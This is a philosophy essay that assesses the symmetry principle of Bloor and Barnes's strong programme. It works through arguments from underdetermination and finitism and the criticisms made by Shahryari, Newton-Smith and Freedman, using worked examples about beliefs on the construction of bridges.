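According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, scholars in many disciplines appeal to underdetermination rather casually, perhaps most prominently sociologists of scientific knowledge. In 2000 two philosophers debated how much such an appeal can establish. One of them, Samir Okasha, considered in *The underdetermination of theory by data and the "strong programme"* the argument that because data underdetermine theories, we need sociological factors to explain why scientists believe the theories they do. He concluded that two earlier critics, J. R. Brown and Larry Laudan, had failed to refute it.

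Okasha himself objects that underdetermination comes in several versions, some trivial and some substantive. One trivial version is that a finite number of observations does not logically entail a general theory. For example, finding timber piles under a hundred old bridges does not entail that the next one has them too. But the hundred bridges could still make the generalisation much more probable than its rivals, and that might explain why engineers accept it. To rule out such explanations, the sociologists would seem to need the stronger thesis that there is always a rival theory the evidence supports equally well. Okasha holds that no one has shown that the version they need is true.

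Jones replied in *Underdetermination and the explanation of theory-acceptance* (2000) that Okasha's criticism is too weak. He thinks there is very good reason to question the step from a theory's being underdetermined to a sociological account of its acceptance. If Jones is right, proving the right version of underdetermination might not rescue the argument, as it would if Okasha's criticism were the only one.

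There are grounds for siding with Jones. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well and a physicist accepts one of them. The evidence then doesn't explain why she prefers it, but the explanation may not be social either. She may never have heard of the rival, or may have thought of her own theory first and seen no need to look further, or may find it easier to picture. Some of these explanations could turn out to be social, since her teachers may have kept the rival off the syllabus. But we would have to look at her education to find that out, because no general thesis about theories and data could establish it.

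This may not be the best way to read Bloor. Shahryari says that Bloor does not think underdetermination alone implies that social factors are at work, and that he does not break the connection between belief and evidence. On this reading, Bloor claims that the relation between evidence and theory is itself partly social, because people need shared assumptions before they can see one thing as evidence for another. This claim is more plausible than the argument Okasha and Jones discuss, but it supports premises 2 and 3 of "The Sociology of Reasons" and not premise 4.

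### Finitism

Barnes and Bloor's other argument is about words and rules. They call their view finitism because it starts from the fact that we learn a concept from a finite number of examples. No new case is exactly like the old ones, so someone has to judge whether it is similar enough in the ways that matter. On their view, past uses of the concept do not settle this, and the word has no meaning fixed in advance that could. The people who use the word work out between them what counts as correct.

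Suppose a county's surveyors have always used "timber pile" for posts of oak or elm driven into the riverbed. They then uncover a post whose lower half is elm and whose upper half is concrete. It is like their earlier examples below the waterline and unlike them above, so they have to decide whether it is a timber pile. They might discuss it over lunch and decide that it is, perhaps because adding a new heading to the register would require a lot of paperwork. Afterwards it will seem obvious to new recruits that such posts are timber piles, and anyone who says otherwise will have made a mistake.

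If this is right, finitism applies to Ana's argument as well. Her first premise is about every bridge in the county from before 1930, and its truth may depend on how the surveyors classified the awkward cases. Her argument is valid only if "timber piles" means the same in the premise and the conclusion. A finitist would say that other people teach us to apply a word in the same way and correct us when we go wrong. The same is true of rules of inference, because we learn these from examples too. This gives Bloor some support for premise 4. If no fact outside the community determines what a rule requires next, apparently nothing outside the community determines which inferences are correct.

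This is the more radical of the two arguments, and it's harder to assess. A list of past uses doesn't seem to logically determine the next one. But most new cases are not like the elm and concrete post. A child who has seen a few dogs will call the next one a dog without consulting anybody, and children everywhere seem to generalise in similar ways. Bloor can accept this, since he thinks natural capacities are necessary for knowledge. But if those capacities sometimes settle how people apply a word, he can't infer from finitism alone that convention settles it. The argument from underdetermination had a similar difficulty, since showing that the missing factor was social also took a further argument.

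It is also unclear how much the community can decide. The surveyors can decide to call the post a timber pile, but this will not make the concrete rot. A finitist will answer that they must apply the word "rot" too, and that past examples do not fix its use either. But it is hard to believe that the bridge stays up only because the surveyors agree about how to use "rot".

### Reasons as a species of social cause

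In a 2011 book that Shahryari quotes, Bloor concludes from these arguments that rational causes are "really nothing more than a species of social causes". He calls his position monism and opposes it to the dualism of philosophers who think that reasons and social causes differ in nature.

Bloor's essay in the Hronszky volume gives some idea of why monism attracts him. He compares sociologists of science with Ferdinand Christian Baur, a nineteenth-century Tübingen theologian who studied the Bible as a historical document. Baur described how Christian doctrine grew out of rivalry and compromise between parties in the early Church, and he doubted that Paul wrote many of the letters attributed to him. He did not try to decide which party had the better theology. On Bloor's account, Baur thought divine influence was the same in kind as the power behind all human and natural processes, so historians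 did not need to look for it as a separate kind of cause. Bloor wants to treat rationality in the same way. He also notes that people accused Baur of attacking Christianity, which Baur had not intended, and believes that readers of the sociology of science make a similar mistake.

Kusch calls the view that all rational entities are social entities "sociologism". By rational entities he means such things as arguments, theories and reasons. As Shahryari reports, he distinguishes two forms of it:

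- Reductive sociologism identifies each type of rational entity with a type of social entity. There would then be laws connecting the two, for instance that arguments of type A are acceptable in social structures of type S.
- Anomalous sociologism identifies particular arguments, theories and reasons, each in its historical setting, with particular social institutions, and denies that there are strict laws connecting the types. The rational "supervenes" on the social, which means that there can be no rational difference without a social one.

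Bloor told Kusch privately that he accepted the reductive form, but Kusch thinks the anomalous form suits Bloor's work better. The anomalous form is also easier to defend. Monks, merchants and modern engineers have all accepted arguments of the same form as Ana's, and a reductionist would have to find a type of social structure that they all shared. Someone who accepts anomalous sociologism can say that the argument was part of one institution in the monastery and another in the counting house.

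This second view has the structure of Davidson's anomalous monism, with the social in place of the physical. But Davidson's argument for identifying mental events with physical ones relied on strict physical laws. An analogous argument would need strict sociological laws, and nobody has found any. Kusch can keep this structure, but to show that reasons are social entities he would have to rely on other arguments, such as those from underdetermination and finitism.

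### Shahryari's objection

Shahryari argues that Bloor's monism undermines his objection to other historians. Bloor's main example of the view he opposes is Imre Lakatos's division of the history of science into an internal and an external part. On Lakatos's view, historians explain the internal part by reconstructing it as rational, and use psychological and social causes only to explain what remains. Bloor calls this asymmetrical, meaning that it cites different types of cause for rational and irrational beliefs. So he must think that reasons and social causes are different types of cause, but he also says that reasons are social causes. If they are, Lakatos has explained every belief by social causes, as the strong programme requires, and Bloor has no grounds for objecting.

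One might reply that symmetry and monism cannot conflict, because symmetry is a rule of method and monism is a claim about what exists. Shahryari answers that monism conflicts with what Bloor assumes when he accuses others of breaking the rule, not with the rule itself. A finitist might say instead that the question of whether reasons and social causes belong to one type has no fixed answer, since experts could classify them either way. Shahryari replies that Bloor himself has classified them both ways.

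Another reply seems more promising. Things can belong to the same type on a broad classification and to different types on a narrow one. Oak and elm piles are both timber, but a surveyor who wanted all the piles under a bridge to be of one type might still object to a mixture. Bloor could say that the asymmetry he objects to is Lakatos's use of one kind of social cause for rational beliefs and other kinds for irrational ones. Anomalous sociologism would allow this reply, because it does not identify types of reason with types of social cause. Shahryari denies that either form of sociologism helps, on the ground that both identify the rational with the social. But if only particular reasons are identical to particular social entities, it is not obvious that the types must be identical too.

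The trouble with this reply is that Bloor would then have to keep to the narrower classification in his own explanations. If a sociologist explains Ana's belief by her training in valid inference and Ben's by his club's mistaken assumption, it is unclear whether she has used one kind of cause or two. Freedman instead proposes replacing symmetry with a principle that allows a finer classification of causes, so that we can identify the distinctive effect of epistemic norms on the people who accept them.

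### Shahryari's ways out

Shahryari does not think his objection destroys the strong programme. He first considers whether Bloor changed his mind. In early works Bloor objects to explaining rational and irrational beliefs by different types of cause, while in later ones he says his target was always the assumption that the rational and the social differ in nature. Bloor could therefore withdraw the claim that Lakatos's explanations are asymmetrical. But he still uses the word "asymmetrical" in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011), his study of a dispute between British and German scientists about how wings produce lift. He would also have to accept the kind of history he has always opposed, in which the Germans adopted the circulation theory because they had good reasons, and the British rejected it because of economic pressures or implausible philosophical attitudes.

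Reasons and social causes may instead belong to different levels of explanation. The historian just described stops when she has found the Germans' reasons, but goes on to look for the social causes of the British view. Her account is lopsided because she asks fewer questions about the Germans, and readers may conclude that social causes did not influence them. This seems to be the best interpretation of Bloor's complaint. It fits his remark that, on the view he rejects, "logic, rationality and truth appear to be their own explanation". It also preserves the question of why Ana's reason was a reason for her. But it no longer implies that Lakatos cites the wrong kind of cause. A follower of Lakatos could meet the complaint by going on to explain how the Germans acquired their standards, and might find that the Germans kept them partly because they worked.

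Shahryari prefers the view that social factors only partly constitute reasons. Reasons and social causes would then differ in type, so explaining rational beliefs by reasons and irrational beliefs by social causes would be asymmetrical after all. Social factors would still contribute to every belief, which is what Bloor needs to claim that every belief requires a sociological explanation. Underdetermination and finitism are compatible with this weaker conclusion and, if the criticisms above are right, support nothing stronger. Shahryari doubts that Bloor already holds this view. Bloor does say that non-social causes help produce knowledge, but knowledge is not the same as reasons, and he calls reasons social without qualification.

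If Bloor adopts this solution, he has to say what else makes something a reason. In Ana's case, one candidate is that her premises support her conclusion. Ben's premises don't support his, however many people in his club think they do. Once Bloor allows that reasons are partly non-social, a critic can ask whether the non-social part helps explain why people like Ana believe what they do.

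## Newton-Smith's case against symmetry

If society supplies only part of what makes something a reason, the other part may help to explain belief, and it may do so on only one side of Bloor's divisions. The philosopher William Newton-Smith argued for something like this in *The Rationality of Science* (1981). He titled its tenth chapter "Strong Programmes", in the plural, because he thought there was an extreme view on each side. He argued that Bloor and Barnes were wrong about symmetry, and that Lakatos and Laudan, whom they were attacking, were wrong about what it takes to explain a scientist's choice.

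### Where Lakatos and Laudan go wrong

Lakatos and Laudan each proposed what Newton-Smith calls a rational model of science, which consists of a goal for science and some principles for choosing between rival theories. They used their models to advise scientists and to explain past changes of theory, and left sociologists only the episodes that did not fit. On this view, Newton-Smith writes, "sociology is only for deviants". He compares this approach with Newton's mechanics, in which a body moving steadily in a straight line needs no force to keep it going, so physicists look for forces only when it speeds up, slows down or turns.

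Newton-Smith objects that a past choice may fit our standards by luck. Suppose that the physicists of some earlier century chose the theory we would have chosen on their evidence. Our standards do not thereby explain their choice, because they may have had other standards or wanted something else from a theory. Our standards would explain it only if rationality worked as an invisible hand, guiding people who took no notice of it. To explain the choice by a rational model, a historian must show that most of the scientists had the model's goal, accepted its principles, and thought the new theory better by those principles. Lakatos hoped that as philosophers improved their account of rationality, they could give rational explanations of episodes that had been left to sociologists. If Newton-Smith is right, they can do this only where the scientists concerned had accepted the improved account.

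Newton-Smith gives the example of Thomas Kuhn's study of the physicist Max Planck. Planck's formula for black-body radiation covered all temperatures. Without it, physicists would have needed one formula for low temperatures and another for high ones. They preferred Planck's partly because they thought it important to unify theories. A historian can give this explanation without thinking unification important herself, and Kuhn doubted that anyone could justify such preferences objectively. Since scientists have changed their minds about what makes a theory good, she will need a different model for each period.

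### Explaining people by their own reasons

Newton-Smith's positive account begins with a philosophy student who is doing well and enjoys the subject, but gives it up for Chinese. The student wants an academic career more than he wants to study what he likes best. He believes that there will be no jobs teaching philosophy, that there may well be some in Chinese studies, and that he can reach the required standard in Chinese. He therefore thinks changing subject is the most likely way to get an academic career, which explains why he does it.

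The explanation would still be correct if philosophy departments in fact badly needed staff, if he had no good evidence about jobs, or if it was foolish of him to want an academic career. Newton-Smith calls it a minimal rational account, or minirat account, because the person giving it does not have to assess the goal or the beliefs. An explanation is a maxirat account if the person giving it endorses the goal or beliefs it cites.

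Almost every action has a minirat account, including many discreditable actions by scientists. A young researcher may back his head of department's theory to get tenure, although he privately thinks it inferior. His goal is not scientific, but we explain his choice in the same way as that of a colleague who backs the theory because she thinks it is the best. A sociologist can ask how a university comes to produce people with either goal. Newton-Smith agrees with Bloor and Barnes about this.

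Newton-Smith makes one exception, for people who act against their own judgment of what is best. No minirat account is available for these actions, and he suggests a psychoanalytic explanation instead, so he says that symmetry, strictly speaking, fails for actions. The exception may not be needed. A smoker who thinks he ought not to light another cigarette still lights it because he wants it. His desire is the same general type of cause as the student's desire for a career.

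### Symmetry as a rule of method

According to Newton-Smith, Barnes and Bloor at first defended symmetry by attacking the notions of truth and reasonableness. If no belief is really more reasonable than any other, we cannot explain beliefs differently according to how reasonable they are. Newton-Smith asks why, in that case, they argue with their colleagues instead of bribing them. Their answer, he reports, is that argument happens to be the best way to persuade academics. He also points out that sociologists have to find out what people believe before they can explain it, and that this requires some judgment about which of those beliefs are true.

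The point about finding out what people believe resembles Davidson's view of interpretation. It is a good argument against anyone who refuses to assess beliefs at all, but it is less clear that Barnes and Bloor refuse. Freedman takes them to object only to the idea that reasons have a source outside human social life. If that is right, they can object to bribery as readily as their colleagues can.

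In a 1979 paper that Newton-Smith quotes, Bloor stated a weaker requirement, which he called methodological symmetry. An investigator may assess the beliefs he studies, and may even use theories that imply an assessment of them, but he must not let his assessment decide what kind of explanation to offer. He should use "the same set of explanatory resources; the same theory; the same factors" for beliefs he shares and beliefs he rejects. Newton-Smith complains that Bloor gives no new argument for this version. He allows that we can judge a rule of method by its results, but he thought this rule had produced few.

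Bloor replied to his critics in an afterword to the 1991 edition of *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, which includes a section titled "Symmetry Lost and Symmetry Regained". He said that the criticisms had given him no reason to alter the text, but *The social construction of social constructionism* (1994), an article about that edition, finds that he now defends substantially weaker claims than the original tenets. An argument against symmetry therefore needs to work against the weaker version too.

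### Isabel and Icabod

Newton-Smith's first argument is about perception. Isabel is sitting on a chair and believes that she is, and her senses are working normally. Icabod is sitting on the floor but sincerely believes that he is on a chair, so he talks about the chair and tries to swing his legs. We explain Isabel's belief by the chair, which causes the sights and sensations that produce her belief. To explain Icabod's, we would look for something like a hallucinogen or a history of psychiatric illness.

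Newton-Smith emphasises that both explanations are causal, but the causal paths differ. The presence of the chair makes Isabel's belief true and is also one of its causes. The absence of a chair makes Icabod's belief false but did not lead him to believe that he was sitting on one. Newton-Smith concludes that with simple perceptual beliefs we cannot begin to decide what kind of explanation to give until we know whether the belief is true.

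But a doctor who found a hallucinogen in Icabod's blood could explain his belief without checking for a chair. If a friend then slid a chair under him and he was too drugged to notice, his belief would become true, and the drug would still explain it. People whose senses work well also have false beliefs. Isabel might look across a dim gallery at a very good painting of a chair and believe that there was a chair against the wall. The two explanations differ in whether the believer perceived the thing the belief is about, which usually, but not always, matches whether the belief is true. A historian who sorted beliefs by their truth would therefore sometimes sort them wrongly.

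It is still unclear whether a different causal path is a different type of cause. Suppose that two smoke alarms go off, one because of smoke and the other because a spider has crawled inside. Only one explanation would include a fire, but an electrician would use the same account of how alarms work for both, since in each case something scattered light onto the sensor. One theory of perception might likewise cover both Isabel and Icabod, with the chair acting on her senses and the drug on his brain. This would satisfy Bloor's demand for the same theory. It is less clear what he means by the same factors, since he can hardly require the chair to have caused Icabod's belief. Perhaps he means that an investigator should look for both chairs and drugs in each case.

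Newton-Smith suspects that Barnes and Bloor might concede these low-level cases. They probably could without losing much, since they already allow for differences in what people encounter. The example counts more strongly against the view that an explanation of a belief must not imply whether the belief is true. If we explain Isabel's belief by saying that she is sitting on a chair, we imply that her belief is true. But in 1979 Bloor had already allowed investigators to use theories that imply an evaluation.

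### The dictates of reason

General and theoretical beliefs need a different kind of explanation, because nobody can see a law of nature the way Isabel sees a chair. Newton-Smith says we often explain these beliefs by giving the believer's justification. For example, a woman might explain why she believes Pythagoras's theorem by producing a proof and showing that she understands it.

We need not find the justification convincing ourselves. Newton-Smith imagines someone living before Copernicus who believes that there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. This makes no sense until we learn that he also believes in a God who created a harmonious world, in which man and the heavens mirror each other. If that were so, the number of virtues would be some evidence of the number of planets. On Newton-Smith's view, we should ask whether the man's experience and other beliefs gave him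 better reason to believe there were seven planets than to disbelieve it or suspend judgment. If they did, he was following what Newton-Smith calls the dictates of reason, and showing this explains his belief. This is a minirat account too, since we have to judge whether some of his beliefs supported others, even if we share none of them.

The contrasting example is a slave owner who defends slavery by claiming that black people are less intelligent than white people. His evidence is much weaker than he would demand for a similar claim about two breeds of horse. His claim also conflicts with his religious belief that God created all men equal in potential. So he falls short of his own standards, and the reasons he gives do not explain why he holds the belief. Newton-Smith suggests that he holds it partly because it serves his interest in cheap labour. Unlike the man who counts virtues, the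 slave owner would no doubt reject the explanation of his own belief.

Newton-Smith concludes that symmetry fails for theoretical beliefs as well. In his view, if someone was following the dictates of reason, we explain the belief by reconstructing the reasoning, and otherwise we look for another kind of explanation. He does not leave every belief we find unreasonable for sociologists to explain, as Lakatos and Laudan might, because a person can reason well from premises that no modern scientist would accept. Nola, in *The Edinburgh connection II*, likewise accuses the strong programme of overlooking an important model for explaining false, irrational and unsuccessful beliefs. He thinks this model removes much of the opposition that the programme's advocates have set up.

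Ana follows the dictates of reason when she infers that the Mill Bridge rests on timber piles. Whether Ben does too depends on his other beliefs. If he shares his club's assumption that the county stopped using timber in 1930, the piles under the Ferry Bridge give him a reason to think that bridge is old, and a minirat account explains his belief in the same way as Ana's. Newton-Smith's distinction is therefore different from the distinction between sound and unsound arguments.

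If Ben has no opinion about later bridges and misses the gap, he isn't following the dictates of reason. But no special interest has distorted his judgment either, since he gains nothing if the Ferry Bridge is old. Newton-Smith allows for such cases, and mentions carelessness and lack of intelligence among the failures that are not rationalisations. The explanation of Ben's belief would then be much like that of Ana's, but would include an oversight.

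Newton-Smith's definition also has a difficulty. He says that someone follows the dictates of reason when what he would offer as his reason really supports the belief. A second slave owner might have grown up with rigged tests and forged reports, with no way of knowing that they are false. They support his belief, and he would cite them if asked. But he may hold the belief only because it protects his income, and would hold it just as firmly if he had never seen them. He is like Davidson's man at the gym, who has a good reason but acts on a different one. By the definition he is following the dictates of reason, yet his reasoning does not explain his belief. Newton-Smith can deal with this by requiring that the reasons be operative, and he does speak elsewhere of someone following the dictates of reason "in coming to have that belief".

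Bloor could object that the historian still lets an assessment decide what kind of explanation to give, even if she now asks what was reasonable for the slave owner rather than for her. The objection has some force if she works out what the evidence supported without ever investigating what influenced anyone's beliefs. But she might instead treat the assessment as a clue. The slave owner demands better evidence about horses, a fact about him that she could learn from his letters and his dealings with breeders. This gives her grounds to suspect that something other than the evidence is influencing him, and she could find such grounds without deciding in advance where to look.

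Newton-Smith thinks science needs an objective notion of reasonableness, but a critic of symmetry can argue without one. Freedman grants that standards of rationality are as local as table manners, but still thinks they have a distinctive effect on the people who accept them. The slave owner would then differ from the man who counts virtues even if all standards were local.

### The standing interest in reason

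Newton-Smith says sociologists are right to be puzzled by philosophers who seem to think that rational belief explains itself. He thinks we need to explain why we tend to stop asking questions once we have seen that someone had good reasons. His explanation is that we all have an interest in following reason, because people who never adjusted their beliefs to their experience would not survive for long. We rarely mention this interest because it is always there, just as an insurance inspector who says that a short circuit caused a fire does not usually mention the oxygen. But when people depart from reason, we want to know what other interest has prevailed.

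This might seem to restore the symmetry that Newton-Smith has just rejected. Different interests explain why people believe what is reasonable and why the slave owner believes something unreasonable. Barnes and Bloor often cite interests as causes, and Newton-Smith himself says that interests play a role in all beliefs.

But the two interests work differently. The slave owner has an interest in holding one particular belief, and would have held it whatever the evidence was. An interest in following reason does not favour any particular belief. If Ana's article had dated the Mill Bridge to 1950, the same interest would have led her to suspend judgment about its piles. The interest may explain why she was guided by what she read, but to explain what she came to believe we also have to mention the article's content. Similarly, two judges may both have an interest in a verdict, but one who wants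 to get it right needs to listen to the evidence, while one who wants the acquittal he has been promised money for does not.

So symmetry returns only if we sort causes so broadly that all explanations by interests count as one type. On a finer classification, an interest in getting things right and an interest in believing something convenient are different types of cause. Newton-Smith has not shown that Bloor must use the finer classification. But if Bloor uses the broader one, he has little reason to complain about Newton-Smith's explanations, since they satisfy symmetry too.

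The standing interest also explains less than it appears to. Ana and Ben both have it, so it cannot explain why she reasoned well and he did not. The need to survive also doesn't give people much reason to be careful about every subject. Someone who ignores the evidence about bears may die young, but people can live long lives while being wrong about black-body radiation. Newton-Smith claims only that survival requires us to follow reason to some extent, which does not explain why physicists hold one another to standards of evidence that most people never apply.

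*Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* suggests looking for an answer in the institutions of science. Because science is a collective activity, whatever rationality scientists develop and sustain should have an institutional basis. Sociologists should explain this basis, and with it the asymmetry between science and non-science. Newton-Smith could welcome this suggestion, since the last chapter of his book asks for a sociological account of why some communities adopt the goal of science. But in a later lecture, *The Role of Interests in Science*, Newton-Smith (1984) concluded that his own subject, philosophy, is to a considerable extent insulated from external influences, and a follower of Bloor would want to know what insulates it.

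### Why Einstein's theory and not another

Newton-Smith also doubts that Barnes and Bloor could find the explanations they want, which he takes to be laws connecting social conditions with beliefs. Bloor had proposed, for instance, that a revolution in mathematical method in the 1840s resulted from the centralised, bureaucratic criteria that German authorities had introduced for academic appointments. Such a law should let us identify the social cause separately from the belief it explains, and Newton-Smith thinks this is harder than it sounds. His example is a dispute among bee researchers. Most of them held that bees dance to show one another where to find nectar, and a dissident group denied it. The two groups are hard to describe except by what they believe about the dance, and if we describe them that way, membership of a group can't explain the belief. He presents this as a difficulty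 that Barnes and Bloor had overlooked, and does not claim that it rules out all such laws.

His main objection is that even if there were such laws, one that predicted only that people would change their minds would not explain what they came to believe. He considers L. S. Feuer's claim that nobody would have listened to radical ideas about space and time around 1905 without first getting used to radical political ideas. If true, this would explain why physicists were ready for some new theory, but not why Einstein's succeeded when those of Lorentz and Poincaré were also available. To explain that, according to Newton-Smith, we need to know what principles physicists used to judge theories.

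This is a good objection to Feuer's explanation, and perhaps to Bloor's explanation of the change in mathematics, but it is weaker against other work in the same tradition. Shapin tries to explain why a long list of mental faculties appealed to the middle class of Edinburgh, and Wynne why physicists at Cambridge liked the ether. These explanations may be wrong, but they concern the content of particular theories.

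Newton-Smith replies that the more precisely we specify the social conditions and the theory, the fewer cases we will have on which to test the law. Eventually there will be only one, and we will be unable to tell a cause from a coincidence. He adds that if we did have such precise laws, we could use them to invent theories by working out what people would believe in various imaginary societies.

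But Newton-Smith does not hold his own explanations to this standard. An account of why physicists preferred Einstein's theory is also about a single episode, and he admits that we have no general theory of human action from which to derive it. Davidson's example of the rock and the window illustrates that we can know what caused something without knowing a law that covers it. If a historian can learn from letters and lectures that a physicist was moved by a principle, she may also be able to learn from them that he was moved by a political hope.

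Reasons do not always settle which theory a scientist will choose, either. In the preceding chapter, Newton-Smith describes two scientists who have considered everything relevant and agree that two theories are tied. Each still finds a different theory more plausible, and neither can say why. He thinks this is rare. When it happens, their reasons explain why they took both theories seriously, but something else has to explain why they chose differently.

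We can avoid some of this dispute by specifying what we are explaining. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, discusses explanations by interests together with a contrastive theory of causal explanation, on which we explain why one thing happened rather than a specified alternative. Political upheaval might explain why physicists accepted a new theory instead of keeping the old one, while their principles explain why they accepted Einstein's instead of Lorentz's. Both explanations could be correct. But the roles can also be reversed, since an experiment can create the demand for a new theory and a social interest can help decide between the candidates.

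### Explaining progress

Newton-Smith thinks that we cannot explain scientific progress without endorsing some of the scientists' beliefs. Scientists today can predict and control the world better than their predecessors could. Even Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, the best-known critics of the idea of a rational scientific method, do not deny this. Newton-Smith's explanation is that later theories contain more truth than earlier ones, although he expects that all of them are strictly speaking false. We then have to explain how scientists found better theories. Their beliefs about method explain this only if there was some truth in them, because most beliefs about method would not have helped. The explanation therefore has to be a maxirat account.

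If a sailor steers north because she believes that the harbour lies to the north, her belief explains her course wherever the harbour is. But to explain why she reached the harbour, we must add that it does lie to the north. The corresponding question about science is why later scientists predict so much more than earlier ones. Barnes avoids it, in passages that Newton-Smith quotes, by describing the history of science as an endless series of models in which our own have no special place. This leaves him with no obvious explanation of the improvement. It would not help him to say, with Bloor, that nobody can prove absolutely that one theory is better than another, because Newton-Smith needs only the weaker claim that the growth of truth is the best explanation of the growth in success.

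Newton-Smith thinks that symmetry fails once we allow this. But the location of the harbour explains why the sailor arrived, not why she believed what she did. Symmetry applies to explanations of belief, so a historian could accept it and still explain progress in Newton-Smith's way. She could not, however, treat the truth of scientific beliefs as irrelevant to everything she wants to know about the history of science.

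Newton-Smith's treatment of failure is also more symmetrical than he suggests. He asks us to imagine a series of theories that gets steadily worse. The scientists may have had false beliefs about method, in which case falsity helps to explain their failure just as truth helps to explain success. If their beliefs about method were basically correct, he would look for a sociological explanation, such as a lack of suitable institutions or a wish to please the church. But he says that institutions also help to explain progress, because scientists needed somewhere to develop and apply their methods. So methods and institutions may both help to explain either success or failure.

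He also says that progress can only be explained by scientists holding partly true beliefs about method and acting on them, but other explanations seem possible. Farmers who keep seed from their heaviest ears of corn because they think heavy ears please the gods will probably improve the crop, even though that belief is false. Scientists may sometimes have followed good procedures for bad reasons, or rivals may have caught mistakes that the people who made them would never have noticed. We would still have to judge the procedures good to explain progress this way, so we could not be neutral about everything. But we would be endorsing what scientists did rather than their beliefs about method, and we might need a sociologist to watch them to find out what they did.

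## What symmetry forbids

Bloor and most of his critics agree that every belief has causes, so much of their dispute is about how finely to sort those causes. If we sort them very broadly, symmetry rules out almost nothing, and if we sort them very finely, no two beliefs will satisfy it. Ana and Ben both believed what they did because of an argument, so to test symmetry we also need someone whose belief didn't come from an argument.

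Cy lives in the same county. He reads an article about the Abbey Bridge, which says that nobody knows who built it and names three local builders who may have built it. One of them was Cy's great-grandfather. Nothing in the article favours him over the other two, but Cy finishes the article certain that his great-grandfather built the bridge, because it flatters him to think so. When a neighbour claims that her family built the town hall, he asks to see the contract. So he breaks a standard he applies to other people, although his belief may well be true. He too says the article convinced him.

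### Three readings

On the weakest reading, symmetry is a verdict rule: the historian's own opinion of a belief must not decide what kind of explanation she looks for. Bloor said this in his 1979 statement of methodological symmetry, and Barnes said much the same in a passage that Newton-Smith quotes. Barnes expected sociologists to go on judging beliefs, but wanted them to keep these judgments out of their explanations. The verdict rule allows a historian to find vanity behind Cy's belief, but forbids her to look for it behind Ben's merely because she thinks his argument is bad.

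Bloor also demands the same resources, theory and factors for every belief. As with Isabel and Icabod, the sensible interpretation is that the historian should consider the same possible causes for every belief, including perception, inference, training and interest. Lewens (2005), in *Realism and the strong program*, defends symmetry as a realist about science. Kusch reports that Lewens takes symmetry to require "the same family of explanatory concepts" for true and false beliefs. Shapin's study of the phrenologists fits this reading, because he mentions both their curiosity about the brain and their class interests.

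A historian can break this shared-stock rule without judging any belief. She might think of engineers as reasonable and amateurs as vain, and so always explain engineers' beliefs by their reasons and amateurs' beliefs by their vanity, without asking whether an engineer was vain or an amateur had an argument.

On the strongest reading, symmetry is the claim that historians will find the same type of cause behind beliefs that meet the believer's own standards and beliefs that break them. The third tenet supports this reading, since it says that the same types of cause "would explain" beliefs on both sides. So does Barnes and Bloor's 1982 essay, where, according to Freedman, they deny that rational and irrational beliefs fall into different "natural kinds". Bloor's later view that reasons are a kind of social cause would make the claim true, but only through the broad classification that leads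 to Shahryari's objection.

The table shows which explanations each reading allows. It assumes that the historian reached the last three by investigating each reader.

| Explanation | Verdict rule | Shared-stock rule | Same-cause claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana believes it because she is right; Ben and Cy are wrong, so it must be vanity | No | No | No |
| Reasons explain what engineers believe, and vanity explains what amateurs believe | Yes | No | No |
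| Ana and Ben each followed an argument, and Ben missed a gap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana followed an argument, and vanity led Cy to his belief | Yes | Yes | No |
| All three grew up trusting the county newspaper | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone might dispute the entry for Ana and Ben under the same-cause claim because Ben breaks a standard he accepts. He would probably give up his belief if someone showed him the gap. But we would normally use the same account of how people do arithmetic to explain both a correct sum and a slip. The slip is a fault in the process and need not involve a different type of cause.

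The same-cause claim is harder to apply to Cy. His wish may have worked partly through inference. Perhaps it made him linger over the paragraph about his great-grandfather and skim the other two, so that what he remembered seemed to support only one conclusion. But the wish would still be one of the causes of his belief, and Ana's belief has no similar cause. The claim therefore seems false, unless we define types of cause so broadly that a wish and a premise count as the same type.

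This doesn't mean that rational beliefs have one type of cause and irrational beliefs another. Ben's belief, like Cy's, falls short of his own standards, but its cause resembles the cause of Ana's. A historian who knew only that a belief fell short of the believer's standards could not tell whether an oversight or a wish had caused it. That is a good reason to keep the verdict rule even if the same-cause claim is false.

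### Freedman's dilemma

Freedman attacks the same-cause claim on grounds that Barnes and Bloor would find hard to dismiss, because she accepts their relativism. She notices that they and their critics share an assumption, which is that symmetry follows if standards of reasoning are social and local. The critics therefore direct their efforts against relativism. Freedman thinks that they could have granted it, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

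1. Norms of reasoning come from human social life and hold only relative to a community.
2. People who accept these norms use them to decide which beliefs to keep and which to give up.
3. So a commitment to a norm is sometimes among the causes of a belief, and may be the decisive one.
4. People form other beliefs without reflecting on any norm, or in spite of the norms they accept.
5. If we sort causes finely enough for "same type" to tell us anything, beliefs of these two sorts have different types of cause, and the same-cause claim is false.
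6. If we sort so broadly that they have the same type of cause, all we have said is that both causes are social, and the claim is empty.

Freedman's norms include avoiding inconsistency, accepting the consequences of one's beliefs, and choosing effective means to one's ends. They fall under a general norm of believing what has good support. Barnes and Bloor agree that people follow such norms, but Freedman thinks that tracing the norms to society shows only where they came from, not what effect they have.

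In one of her examples, she glances out one morning, sees a bird on her windowsill, and believes without reflection that it is there. The next day she asks herself whether she formed that belief reliably. She had been wide awake, the sun was out, nothing blocked her view, and she had heard the bird chirp. She concludes that the belief was reliable, and now believes on reflection that there was a bird there. We have to mention her norms of reliability to explain the later belief, but only her eyesight to explain the earlier one.

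This shows that norms can affect what causes a belief. But Freedman says that both of her beliefs were rational, so the example shows that rational beliefs can have more than one type of cause. Bloor has no reason to deny that. It would be a problem for him only if one of these types could never cause an irrational belief, and the bird example gives us no reason to think so.

Freedman's other main example is a woman she knows, a Jehovah's Witness. A man she had met and had a drink with at a bar raped her. Other survivors have told her that she is in no way responsible. But her religion forbids drinking and flirting, her community blames her, and she blames herself, because she thinks this is the only rational explanation of what happened. Freedman argues that the woman weighed two opposing views against the norms of her community, and that these norms were decisive. If so, an explanation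 that left them out would miss the main cause of her belief.

Freedman says that in such a case the explanation depends on how the belief is evaluated "by the individual, by her society, by us". She understands symmetry to forbid this. But the verdict rule forbids only the use of our own evaluation. The woman's judgment that the belief was rational is a fact about her, and a sociologist can report it while thinking it badly mistaken. The example is therefore compatible with methodological symmetry. It counts against the same-cause claim only if we compare the woman's belief with one like Cy's, which he formed despite a norm he accepts.

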